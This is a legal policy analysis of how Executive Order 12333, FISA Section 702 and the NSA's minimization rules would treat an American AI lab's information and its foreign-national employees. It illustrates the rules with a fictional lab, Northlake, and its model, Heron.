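The manual may not apply to a security assessment. It governs foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and it expressly excludes the NSA's work as National Manager for National Security Systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the president signed a policy designating the NSA's director for that role, which the director already held under Executive Order 12333. The manual also excludes other missions that the Secretary of Defense specifically authorizes, such as security vulnerability studies in support of civil authorities.

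An assessment of a private lab might fit this last description. If so, the Defense Department's ordinary policies and any conditions the Secretary set would govern the work, and the manual's five-year limit would not apply. The text leaves room for the NSA to have more freedom with secrets a lab showed it voluntarily than with secrets it picked up by accident, which would be strange.

If the NSA treated the assessment as intelligence work instead, the manual would apply but would give the lab little protection. Consent makes the collection lawful, and the agency may permanently keep what it collects with consent if it reasonably believes an intelligence mission requires the information. It may also pass the information to other intelligence agencies so they can decide whether it is relevant to them. Consent can be oral or even implied, and the NSA's own general counsel judges whether a notice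 was clear enough to imply it. A lab would therefore be wise to negotiate a written agreement on what the assessors may keep and who else may see it.

### Data that agencies can buy

The largest gap may be in the definition of "publicly available". In the NSA's manual, the term includes information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A data broker's files can therefore count as publicly available if the broker sells them to anyone who pays. Those files might show where a lab's engineers live, when they visit a data center and which of them have money problems.

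When purchased data is classed as public, the NSA may intentionally collect it about a US person for any authorized intelligence mission, without showing that it is foreign intelligence. The least-intrusive-means rule favors public sources, and the manual's instruction to collect no more than is reasonably necessary does not apply to publicly available information. The agency must still consider whether the volume and sensitivity of a purchase call for the director's approval and extra safeguards, but it makes these decisions internally.

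A broker would be unlikely to sell a lab's weights, but it could sell the information a spy needs to choose an employee to recruit or impersonate. An agency that assesses labs would know how useful that information is. The definition also includes anything the public can reach online, so a literal reading would cover weights that a thief had posted there.

### How firm the order is

Executive Order 12333 works mainly because agencies obey the president. Section 3.7(c) of the White House text says the order is "intended only to improve the internal management of the executive branch" and creates no right enforceable against the government. The manual and annex contain similar disclaimers. If the NSA collected a lab's research in breach of the order, the lab could not sue over the breach itself. It could complain to Congress or to an inspector general, and it might have a claim under the Constitution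 or a statute.

A president can also rewrite the order, as Bush did in July 2008. Aftergood (2008) reported in *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities* that the American Civil Liberties Union thought the new version weakened protections against domestic spying, and that members of Congress also objected. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, calls the order a guardrail that a president would have to weaken, reinterpret or remove before turning foreign intelligence tools on Americans. Reinterpretation is probably the greatest danger to a lab, because the public text would stay the same.

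Officials can make exceptions to the manual without involving the president. The Assistant Attorney General for National Security must normally approve them. When an immediate or grave threat to national security leaves no time for this, the NSA's director or the agency's senior representative present may approve the exception and notify the lawyers afterward. The agency must still obey the Constitution and statutes. New procedures under the order must go to the congressional intelligence committees, but the order does not require anyone to publish them.

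Some protection would survive if a president revoked the whole order. FISA would still govern much of the surveillance inside the United States. Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2015 also requires the five-year limit on keeping communications, with exceptions. Unless new rules replaced them, a lab would lose the bar on collecting information about its domestic activities, the least-intrusive-means rule and the limits on signals intelligence that FISA does not reach.

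Part 2 does not seem to have changed recently, since the Defense Department's online copy of the order lists no amendment after July 30, 2008. But new technology can weaken a rule even if its text stays the same. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. Retention limits, for example, matter more if a model can read everything in storage than if analysts have time for only a small part of it.

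The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, covers some of the same subjects, with one section on the NSA's role in signals intelligence and another on procedures for sharing nonpublic information about US persons. Statutory rules would be firmer than the order's because a president could not repeal them alone.

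## What FISA and its minimization rules add

Only Congress can change FISA, whereas a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333. Congress passed the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had long spied on people in the United States because of their politics. FISA created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve surveillance in advance. It also provides for criminal penalties and civil liability, so a lab could in principle sue over an unlawful wiretap if it found out about it.

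### Court orders for surveillance of Americans

Title I of FISA covers electronic surveillance inside the United States. To wiretap an American lab, the government would normally need the Attorney General's approval and then an order from the FISA court. The judge hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that the lab is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that it uses the targeted phone line or account. Other titles cover physical searches, devices that record who contacts whom, and some business records.

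FISA protects slightly more companies than the executive order does. A lab incorporated in the United States generally stops being a US person only if a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling it. A lab under secret foreign control remains a US person, although it would also be a "foreign power" that the government could wiretap with the court's approval.

FISA's main weakness is that much of its coverage depends on where the government collects communications. Suppose a lab in Texas emails a chip supplier in Taiwan. If the NSA copies the email from a cable in Oregon, FISA applies even if the target is the supplier. If the NSA copies it from a cable near Taiwan while targeting the supplier, Title I does not apply and only the executive order's rules protect the lab. If the NSA targets the lab itself, Title I applies wherever the NSA copies the email.

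Until 2008, the Attorney General could approve surveillance of Americans abroad without a judge. Congress then added Title VII, whose sections 703 and 704 required a court order to target a US person outside the country, such as a lab's chief executive on a trip to Paris. Section 703 applied when the government collected the communications inside the United States, and section 704 when it collected them abroad. Either way, the judge had to find probable cause that the person was an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power. Orders lasted up to 90 days. Under section 704, the judge could not review the methods the government planned to use.

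Both sections lapsed with the rest of Title VII on June 12, 2026. Existing orders remained valid until they expired, so the last 90-day order would have ended by about September 10. The Attorney General alone can now again approve surveillance of the executive in Paris, under section 2.5 of Executive Order 12333. Joel (2023), a former civil liberties official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), warned of this in *The Expiration Date on Privacy Protections for Americans Abroad*, when an earlier expiration date was approaching. Joel noted that the probable-cause standard stays the same, but a political appointee applies it instead of a judge. The change probably matters little to most lab employees, since few are plausible foreign agents.

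| Part of FISA | Target and place of collection | What the court approves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I | A foreign power or its agent, with collection mostly inside the United States | Each target | In force |
| Section 703 | A US person abroad, with collection inside the United States | Each target, for up to 90 days | Repealed |
| Section 704 | A US person abroad, with collection abroad | Each target, for up to 90 days | Repealed |
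| Section 702 | Foreigners abroad, with help from US companies | Yearly certifications and procedures | Repealed, but collection continues |

### How Section 702 works

Each year, under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications describing the categories of foreign intelligence they want, along with procedures for targeting people and handling the results. If the court approves these, analysts choose the targets without needing its approval for each one, and the government directs American companies to hand over the targets' communications. The government estimates it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

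The certifications that the court approved in March 2025 covered terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments, according to an ODNI news release (2025). A Chinese ministry is part of a foreign government, so the US government would not need a separate AI category to monitor the ministry's AI program.

An American lab cannot lawfully be a target under Section 702. The government may not intentionally target anyone known to be in the United States, or a US person anywhere. It also may not intentionally collect messages it knows are entirely between people in the United States, so emails between two engineers in a lab's Texas office should not be collected under Section 702. The 2024 law that last renewed Section 702 requires the Justice Department to check every year that no target was a known US person. The department's inspector general must audit a sample of the targeting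 decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

Section 702, like the Defense Department annex, forbids reverse targeting. The ban applies "if the purpose of such acquisition is to target a particular, known person" believed to be in the United States. FISA counts corporations as persons, so the NSA could not target a Canadian contractor just to read what an American lab sends him. But it may target a researcher at a Chinese state laboratory to learn what he is doing, even if he writes to American labs every week. The targeting is allowed even if the NSA welcomes those emails, as long as getting them is not the purpose.

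The ban on reverse targeting is hard to enforce because a lawful purpose and an unlawful one could produce the same intercepts. The yearly check for US persons would not catch a violation, since the official target is a foreigner. Justice Department lawyers also review the NSA's written reasons for choosing each account, so they have a better chance of noticing a violation. A Senate bill, S. 3893, has a section on reverse targeting and another that would require the court to review targeting decisions.

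### What happens to an email about an American lab

Minimization procedures limit what the government may do with information about Americans after collecting it. The rules below come from the National Security Agency's Section 702 procedures of July 2024, which the government released in May 2025. ODNI released a later set in September 2025, and the court's order of March 2026 is still secret, so some details may have changed.

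Suppose the NSA has targeted the email account of an official in Beijing who uses an American provider. The official emails a colleague in Singapore, describing how Northlake, a fictional Delaware lab, trains its new model, Heron. The official also writes that the training is behind schedule and that a contact has stolen a Northlake employee's password.

The NSA may collect this email because its sender is a target. If the email were between two people who were not targets and only mentioned the official, the NSA would have no authority to collect it and would have to destroy any copy it obtained. The agency once collected some messages that were only "about" its targets, but the 2024 law bars it from resuming the practice under Section 702.

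**Review.** An analyst who reads the email must decide whether it is foreign or domestic and whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. It is foreign because at least one correspondent is outside the United States. It also "concerns" a US person because it discusses Northlake and contains nonpublic information. The analyst must destroy information about Northlake once it is clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the collection, which might cover a remark about its cafeteria food. The stolen password is foreign intelligence because FISA's definition includes information needed to protect against foreign spying.

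Northlake's method for training Heron is a harder case. Under FISA, information about a US person counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary for a purpose such as national defense, and it must usually relate to a foreign power or foreign territory. The method doesn't qualify by itself, but Beijing's knowledge of it might. An analyst would have difficulty reporting what Beijing knows without also reporting the method.

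**Retention.** The NSA may keep the email for five years after the certification that authorized its collection expires. If the certification expires in March 2027, the NSA could keep the email until March 2032 even if nobody read it. A senior NSA official can extend the period for a whole category of communications, and the court must receive notice. The five-year limit does not apply if the NSA could share the email with Northlake's name in it. Because this exception covers "communications" and not single sentences, the password could seemingly justify keeping the paragraph about training too.

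The procedures also let the NSA keep "technical information", including passwords and encryption keys, for as long as it uses that information to break codes or make data readable. This provision does not permit the agency to log in to Northlake's network with the stolen password.

When the NSA shares a report outside the agency, it normally masks US persons by replacing their names with general terms, such as "a US company". The rest of the report must not let a reader reasonably connect the information with an identifiable US person. This standard should be hard to meet for AI labs because there are so few of them. If a report describes a US company that trained a model on 200,000 chips in Texas, many readers could guess the company, so the analyst would have to leave out more than the name.

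The NSA may include Northlake's name if the recipient needs it for official duties and the email meets one of several criteria. An FBI agent, for example, would need the name to warn the company. The email meets at least two of the criteria, because Northlake may be the target of a foreign power's intelligence activities and the email is evidence of a crime, the theft, that the NSA could report to law enforcement. The procedures permit a warning but do not require one.

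Another criterion allows the name when it is "necessary to understand foreign intelligence information or assess its importance". This criterion would matter most for the training method. The importance of a report that Beijing has learned an American lab's secret depends on whether the lab is the country's leading one or a start-up. By that reasoning, officials could often justify naming a lab when foreigners discuss its work.

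The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can receive some of the NSA's Section 702 material before anyone has removed Americans' names. Each agency then applies its own minimization rules. The FBI may normally put this material into its analytic systems only if the target is relevant to an open, full national security investigation. Under separate rules, the agencies may also search the material they hold for information about Americans.

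Foreign governments usually get information about Americans only on the same terms as other recipients. However, the NSA may send them unminimized material if it needs help with translation or technical content. The foreign officials who help may not use the information for anything else or keep a permanent record of it. An email full of machine learning details could need such help, so Northlake's method might reach an allied agency under a promise not to use it. The lab would have no practical way to check whether the ally kept this promise.

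Compared with the executive order, these procedures mainly add outside supervision. A court reviews them every year, and Justice Department lawyers report some problems to it. The time limits are not much stricter than the Defense Department's rules for other signals intelligence. Officials could still learn a lot about Northlake from this one email without violating any rule.

### Whether a model's name identifies its maker

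The Section 702 procedures include the manual's rule that a product's brand name does not identify a US person, which predates chatbots by decades.

The rule works for AI models in ordinary cases. If an intercepted email mentions that a Chinese programmer uses Claude to write code, a report can name Claude without revealing anything private about Anthropic. The name may be the most useful part, since officials can learn from it which American product a foreign agency relies on.

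The sentence about Northlake's delay is different, because a report could say "Heron's training is three months late" without naming the company, and anyone who follows AI would still know whose training it was. The brand-name rule alone seems to allow this, but the masking rule separately requires that readers be unable to connect the information with an identifiable US person. The more sensible reading is that an analyst may name Heron as a product somebody uses, but must mask the name when the report is really about Northlake's business. No public ruling applies either rule to an AI model, and the NSA's lawyers could read them differently.

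### The provisions on security vulnerabilities

Two provisions in the procedures are about government systems, though they could be misread as permission to use intercepted messages to study the weaknesses of American companies.

The first concerns domestic communications that the NSA collects by mistake, for example because it didn't know a target had traveled to the United States. The NSA must normally destroy these, but its director may make a written exception for a single message that is necessary to understand a security vulnerability "of a United States Government or National Security system". An ordinary AI lab's network is neither, so this exception would not cover a message that revealed a vulnerability in Northlake's network. The director could still keep the message for another reason, such as that it contains significant foreign intelligence. If Northlake ran a classified system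 for the Pentagon, the vulnerability exception might cover that system, but not the company's other computers.

The second provision lets the NSA use Section 702 information for "vulnerability or network assessments" and keep it for one year for that purpose. The assessments must serve "to ensure that NSA systems are not or have not been compromised", so the provision gives the agency no special permission to keep intercepts to assess an AI lab.

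A masking exception more relevant to labs allows the NSA to share a US person's identity when it is necessary to understand "a communications or network security vulnerability". The exception is not limited to government systems. If Beijing's emails revealed a flaw in Northlake's network, the NSA could name Northlake in a report to officials who needed to know. The exception covers only the sharing of information the NSA already has, so the agency could not use it to search for flaws in Northlake's network. It also does not specify who needs to know. The FBI agents who would warn Northlake are the obvious recipients, but the text does not limit recipients to defenders.

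### When the government orders a lab to help

The government can also direct a lab to hand over data. Many foreigners use American chatbots, and their conversations may include business plans, computer code and private worries. The government may want a Section 702 target's chatbot conversations just as it wants the target's email.

FISA limits these orders to "electronic communication service providers", which include phone companies, email services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. The definition doesn't mention AI labs, but a lab that runs a chatbot processes and stores its users' messages on its own or rented computers, so it probably qualified even before 2024.

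The 2024 law removed much of the remaining doubt by adding "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. The law excludes businesses that mainly serve as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, which suggests how broad the basic definition is. A lab that sold only specialized software could now qualify because of the servers it uses, and so could the owner of a building where a lab rents space for its computers. The definition also includes a provider's employees and custodians, so on a literal reading the government could give a directive to one of the lab's engineers instead of its lawyers.

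A provider that receives a directive must immediately supply all the "information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect the target's communications. The government pays for the help, and nobody may sue the provider for giving it. The provider may ask the court to cancel the directive, and a judge must then conduct an initial review within five days of getting the case. A provider that disobeys a court order to comply can be held in contempt, and Fortune (2026) reports that companies that refuse face hefty fines.

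These directives do not let the NSA lawfully obtain a lab's model weights, because the collection must target a foreigner abroad and the weights are not that person's communications. But to hand over one user's chats, a lab might have to explain where it stores conversations, which employees can read them and how it separates accounts. An assessor looking for weaknesses would ask many of the same questions.

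The power to issue directives also gives the NSA an interest that could conflict with good security advice. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a provider cannot hand over the content of end-to-end encrypted messages because it cannot decrypt them. A lab that deleted chats quickly or stored them in a form only the user could read would be safer from thieves but less useful to the NSA, so an NSA assessor might hesitate to recommend these measures. The conflict is limited, because chat records are only part of what a lab must secure and these measures do little to protect model weights. Still, surveillance law creates the conflict, and the lab's status as a US person does not prevent it.

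It is hard to know how often labs receive such directives. FISA lets companies publish rough counts of the orders they get, but some of these reports must leave out the first order for a new product until 540 days have passed. A lab could therefore hand over foreigners' conversations with a new AI service for well over a year before its published counts included the order.

### The lapse of June 2026

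Title VII was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to June 12 and then let it lapse. Collection under Section 702 did not stop, because an older law keeps existing orders, authorizations and directives in effect until they expire. The Brennan Center reports that the court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, which would let collection continue until March 2027.

Some people doubted this would work. News From The States quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, warning of "high-stakes litigation" and a real possibility that collection would stop. But the government has the stronger legal position. Yahoo refused to obey a directive in 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired, and the court ruled that the directive was still valid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026)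 adds that providers keep their protection from lawsuits and that the court can still punish those that disobey. An AI lab that already has a directive should therefore expect to have to comply.

It is less clear whether the government could now send a first directive to a lab that had none in June. The law preserves both the yearly authorizations and the directives, and Title VII continues to apply to both. The government could argue that the authorizations would be of little use if it could not direct new companies to help. The lab could reply that Congress preserved only directives that already existed.

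If the certifications expire without a replacement, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company. It would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which many current targets might not be. The NSA would probably learn less about American labs from American providers. It could still collect abroad under Executive Order 12333, where no court approves the procedures each year. In June, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee, also urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The president would then control rules that Congress and a court had helped to set.

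As of December 4, Congress had not renewed Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner are pushing to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill and quotes Himes, who expects the next Congress to produce "a very different 702".

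The public debate is mostly about whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. For AI labs, the definition of a provider may matter as much. One bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged, keeping the broad 2024 definition, while S. 3893 would narrow it.

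## Information about labs collected while watching foreigners

Targeting rules make it hard for the NSA to spy on an American lab directly. They do much less to keep the lab's information out of the agency's databases, because the foreigners the NSA may watch write to American labs, discuss them and steal from them. The argument that surveillance law removes the conflict of interest holds only if little of value reaches the agency this way.

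### Incidental, reverse and accidental collection

Agencies call it incidental collection when they acquire the communications of someone who was not the target, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, an official overview. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, also uses the term for information about a US person in a target's messages. An agency that targets a hacking unit expects to read about the unit's victims, so incidental collection isn't a mistake. All three federal appeals courts that have considered incidental collection under Section 702 held that it needs no warrant, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

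Northlake, the fictional Delaware lab that makes the model Heron, can illustrate how incidental collection differs from three things people confuse with it.

| Term | Example | Position under Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The NSA chooses Northlake's own email accounts for collection | Unlawful, because Northlake is a US person |
| Incidental collection | The NSA targets a foreign hacker and reads what he writes about Northlake | Lawful |
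| Reverse targeting | The NSA targets a Canadian contractor as a pretext for reading Northlake's emails to him | Unlawful |
| Accidental collection | The NSA targets an account that it takes for a foreign hacker's, but a Northlake engineer in Texas uses it | Possibly an innocent mistake, but the NSA must stop and normally destroy what it collected |

### A hacked lab

Suppose hackers in a foreign army break into Northlake, and the hackers use an American company's email and cloud storage. An NSA analyst proposes targeting their accounts. Three specially trained analysts review every such proposal, and this one is easy to approve because the hackers work for a foreign government.

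The American company then hands over the contents of the accounts. In one message, two hackers discuss Northlake's network, including a flaw in its remote-access software that gets them past the login page. They attached an archive of stolen files containing some training code, a year of emails between two engineers in Texas, and a map of the servers that hold Heron's weights.

The NSA has those emails because a hacker stole them first, and it could not lawfully have used Section 702 to take them from the engineers' accounts. According to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a search of the collected data can retrieve Americans' communications with a target and those "in the possession of" a target. If the hacker had stored a stolen copy of Heron's weights in the same account, the NSA could presumably have obtained that too.

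The agency may keep information about the hackers' plans and the flaw they are using, because it is clearly foreign intelligence. It could probably justify keeping the training code too, for the same reason it could justify keeping the training method in the Beijing official's email.

The analysts may next want to know whether other foreign hackers are interested in Northlake. They can search the NSA's Section 702 data for the lab's name or email addresses, which would be a US-person query. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving much else. In this case, the first intercept provides those facts. NSA lawyers must approve the search term before anyone uses it on the content of messages. The search collects no new data, but it gathers mentions of Northlake from many targets' messages, and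 the result could amount to a file on the lab's weaknesses.

An NSA assessor preparing to visit Northlake could not run this search just to study the lab's network, because that would not be a search for foreign intelligence. But a search for foreign attacks on Northlake would be lawful and might return many of the same documents.

A year later, Northlake invites the NSA to assess its security. The agency already has the server map, the engineers' emails and a way in that worked at least once. If the hackers left few traces, Northlake may not know about the theft.

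### What the NSA may tell the lab

As with the stolen password, the NSA may have the FBI warn Northlake. PCLOB describes a case in which the FBI used Section 702 data to discover Chinese efforts to hack an American transportation hub, then alerted the hub's network operators so they could limit the damage. The FBI could name the flawed software and advise Northlake to fix it, without mentioning any intercept.

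But even a short warning can expose a source. Suppose only five people in the hacking unit know about the flaw. If Northlake fixes it the morning after they discuss it, they may guess that someone is reading their messages and abandon their accounts. The NSA could then no longer use those accounts to track the unit's other victims. The National Security Act makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. Since a warning is optional, the NSA could lawfully delay it, or leave out which files the hackers took and whose password they used.

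An invited assessment gives the agency more choices. The assessors could look for the flaw with their own tests and report it as an ordinary finding, which would protect both the lab and the source. They could advise Northlake to replace the software for an invented reason, which would make the lab safer but the report misleading. Or they could say nothing until the operation against the hackers is over, leaving Northlake with a report that omits a flaw the NSA knows about. No public record shows how the agency has handled such a case at an AI lab.

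Northlake might still be better off with the NSA than with a private auditor who has never seen the intercepts. The NSA may know which labs foreign hackers have attacked and how they got in, so it can test the most likely routes first. Searches using a victim's name can also reveal what the hackers want and help the government develop patches.

The same intercepts create both the benefit and the conflict. Assessors who can read them are better informed but have a source to protect. If the NSA withholds the intercepts, the assessors can report their findings freely, but they lose some of the knowledge that made the agency worth inviting. Someone else at the NSA would also still know about the flaw and have to decide whether to tell the lab.

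In most cases the NSA would probably want to stop a foreign army from stealing from an American lab, so their interests would mostly agree. The NSA would be most tempted to stay silent when its source is very valuable and the lab has little left to lose, for instance because the hackers have already copied the weights. Northlake would still want to know about the theft, since it might need to change its passwords, dismiss someone or tell its customers.

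### How often US persons appear in the data

The latest official figures are in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which covers 2025. The FBI's figures run from December to November.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Section 702 targets, all of them foreigners abroad | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person terms for searching content: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center combined | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
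| US-person searches of metadata alone: NSA | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| US-person search terms: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA reports that refer to a US person | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
| NSA reports that openly name a US person | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| US-person identities that the NSA unmasked at another agency's request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

Section 702 data contributed to 24 percent of the NSA's intelligence reports in both 2024 and 2025, according to PCLOB. Much of the rest presumably drew on collection under Executive Order 12333, for which ODNI publishes no comparable count of US-person searches.

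None of these figures separates companies from individuals. ODNI counts both as US persons, and PCLOB's staff note that in many cases the "person" in a query is a company or association. A single lab could also account for dozens of search terms, such as email addresses, so the number of terms doesn't show how many US persons were searched for. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether the NSA searched for any AI lab in 2025. Even the government doesn't know how many Americans' communications it collects incidentally, and says it has been unable to devise an "accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate".

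The figures offer some clues about companies. ODNI attributes the 2025 jump in unmasked identities to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to compromise American critical infrastructure, and a similar report accounts for the 2023 peak. Many of those identities probably belonged to potential victims, so a high number may partly reflect efforts to warn people. The FBI estimates that it used 786 of its search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the US person concerned. Another 3,934 related to a US person who was the target or subject of an FBI investigation.

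Masking seems to give companies less anonymity than it used to. The share of these NSA reports that openly name a US person rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 49 percent in 2025, and ODNI does not explain why. When a report masks a name, officials can ask for it, and in 2025 agencies approved about 94 percent of such requests at least in part. That figure covers all kinds of intelligence, not just Section 702, and leaves out one agency whose numbers are missing.

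Only 49 US persons were targets of probable-cause FISA orders in 2025, so an American lab is much more likely to appear in NSA reports because of a foreign target than as a target itself. How often this happens to AI labs is less clear. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, shows that Section 702 contributed to 89 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on emerging technology and 95 percent of that on cyber threats. Since foreign interest in AI labs falls under both subjects, the agencies very probably receive some information about the labs this way.

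### Whether searches need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and one federal court has held that the amendment generally requires a warrant for US-person queries. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains the case. The authorities arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, in September 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence derived from Section 702.

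In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the government did not need a warrant to incidentally collect a defendant's emails. But it treated a later search of the stored emails as a separate event that also had to be reasonable, and it sent the case back to the trial court to examine the searches.

The trial court then held that a US-person query presumptively requires a warrant. It found that the foreign intelligence exception did not apply, because agents had searched over many months and the government could not explain how getting a warrant would have hindered them. The court still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. The Congressional Research Service dates the ruling to February 2025, while Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* dates it to December 2024. A second appeal was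 still pending in late March 2026. The FISA Court, by contrast, held in 2024 that these searches need no warrant.

Even if Hasbajrami wins the appeal, the ruling may do little to protect a lab. Courts usually remedy an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial, and there is no trial when an assessor keeps quiet about a flaw. The case also concerned a man's own emails with foreigners, and it is unclear whether a company would have the same protection for files that a hacker stole from it.

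Several bills in Congress would require warrants. The Brennan Center wants agents to get a warrant or a Title I order before reading any American communications collected incidentally. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of Section 702, opposes renewing it this year without major reforms and told Sledge in November that real reform had never felt so close.

ODNI objects that agencies often run these searches as a first step, before they could show probable cause. A hacking victim such as Northlake, for example, has done nothing that would justify a warrant against it. PCLOB's staff also worry that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline already deter FBI agents from running proper searches, which could leave some victims without a warning. The point about victims makes sense whoever raises it, but the staff strongly favor the program, and their report deserves some caution because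 the board had only one member when they published it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes the objection that the board no longer has the multiple members or the independence it was meant to have.

Consent could solve much of this problem. According to Brookings, a warrant amendment that the Biden administration opposed would have exempted searches the person consented to and searches for known signs of a cyberattack. A consent rule would suit AI labs well, since they could agree to searches meant to protect them and would at least know that the government might be running such searches.

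The NSA could still learn about the flaw in Northlake's software under a warrant rule for queries, because its analysts found the flaw by reading the hackers' own messages, which required no US-person query. The rule would only make it harder for them to search for everything else that foreigners had written about the lab. The Brennan Center's broader proposal might also stop them from reading the engineers' stolen emails, but they could still read the hackers' description of the way in.

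## Employees who are not US persons

A lab's status as a US person does not extend to its employees. Citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders) are US persons wherever they were born. An engineer on a temporary work visa is not, even after ten years at the lab. Surveillance law therefore protects the company better than it protects some employees who may know as much about its models as anyone there.

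News coverage often confuses foreign birth with foreign nationality. When the government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order covered the company's "foreign-born employees", although Anthropic had said "foreign national". Rumors then spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a prominent Anthropic researcher born in Slovakia. But Karpathy has a green card and was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful*.

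### How many lab employees are foreign nationals

No frontier lab seems to publish how many of its researchers are foreign nationals, so outsiders have to work from visa records. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). The approvals equal about 4 percent of that headcount.

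That is a poor estimate of the share of foreign nationals. Some of the 219 have probably left or become permanent residents, which would make the estimate too high. But it leaves out everyone on other visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, and recent graduates who work on student visas. The total also includes sales staff and lawyers. The share among researchers is probably well above 4 percent.

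Broader visa counts don't show how many employees at the AI labs are not US persons. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta received approvals for around 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, second only to Amazon, but that figure covers the whole company. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 H-1B workers in AI jobs for fiscal 2024. It identified 811 by job title and the other 232 because they had tech jobs at small AI companies. This method could easily miss people at the large labs, where a researcher's title is often "member of technical staff".

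The figures for foreign birth are much higher. Lawfare reports that six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States. The Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found at least one immigrant founder at 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups. These figures show how much the industry owes to immigration but have little bearing on surveillance law, because people born abroad can be US persons. Elon Musk, one of the founders the institute mentions, was born in South Africa and is a US citizen.

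Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals and that foreigners work on the models at all the major labs. It gave no numbers, but outsiders probably can't say more than this with confidence.

Immigration policy also affects how long an employee remains a non-US person. Rahman reports that the Trump administration suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a certification program that is a key step toward many employment-based green cards. An engineer whose application stalls for three years lacks the protections of a US person for that much longer.

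### An engineer on a work visa in Texas

Suppose Northlake, the fictional Delaware lab, employs Tomasz, a Polish engineer on an H-1B visa. He can copy the weights of Northlake's model, Heron, and nobody suspects him of anything.

While Tomasz is in Texas, the law treats him much like his American colleagues. The NSA may not target him under Section 702, which excludes anyone known to be in the United States. The government would normally need a FISA Court order to wiretap him, based on probable cause that he is an agent of a foreign power. Executive Order 12333's limits on intrusive techniques also apply to everyone inside the country.

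Tomasz very likely also has constitutional protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. But the Court suggested that the amendment protects foreigners who have developed a sufficient connection with the United States, and someone who lives and works in Texas should qualify.

The main difference is in who counts as a foreign agent. Goitein (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Review and Reform*, that the definition for a US person requires potential involvement in certain crimes, such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism. The definition for anyone else is much wider under FISA, and can be met simply by acting in the United States as an employee of a foreign government. If Tomasz also had a small paid job advising Poland's digital ministry, and did it openly from his apartment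 in Texas, the government might be able to get an order against him, but the same job would not be enough for an order against an American colleague.

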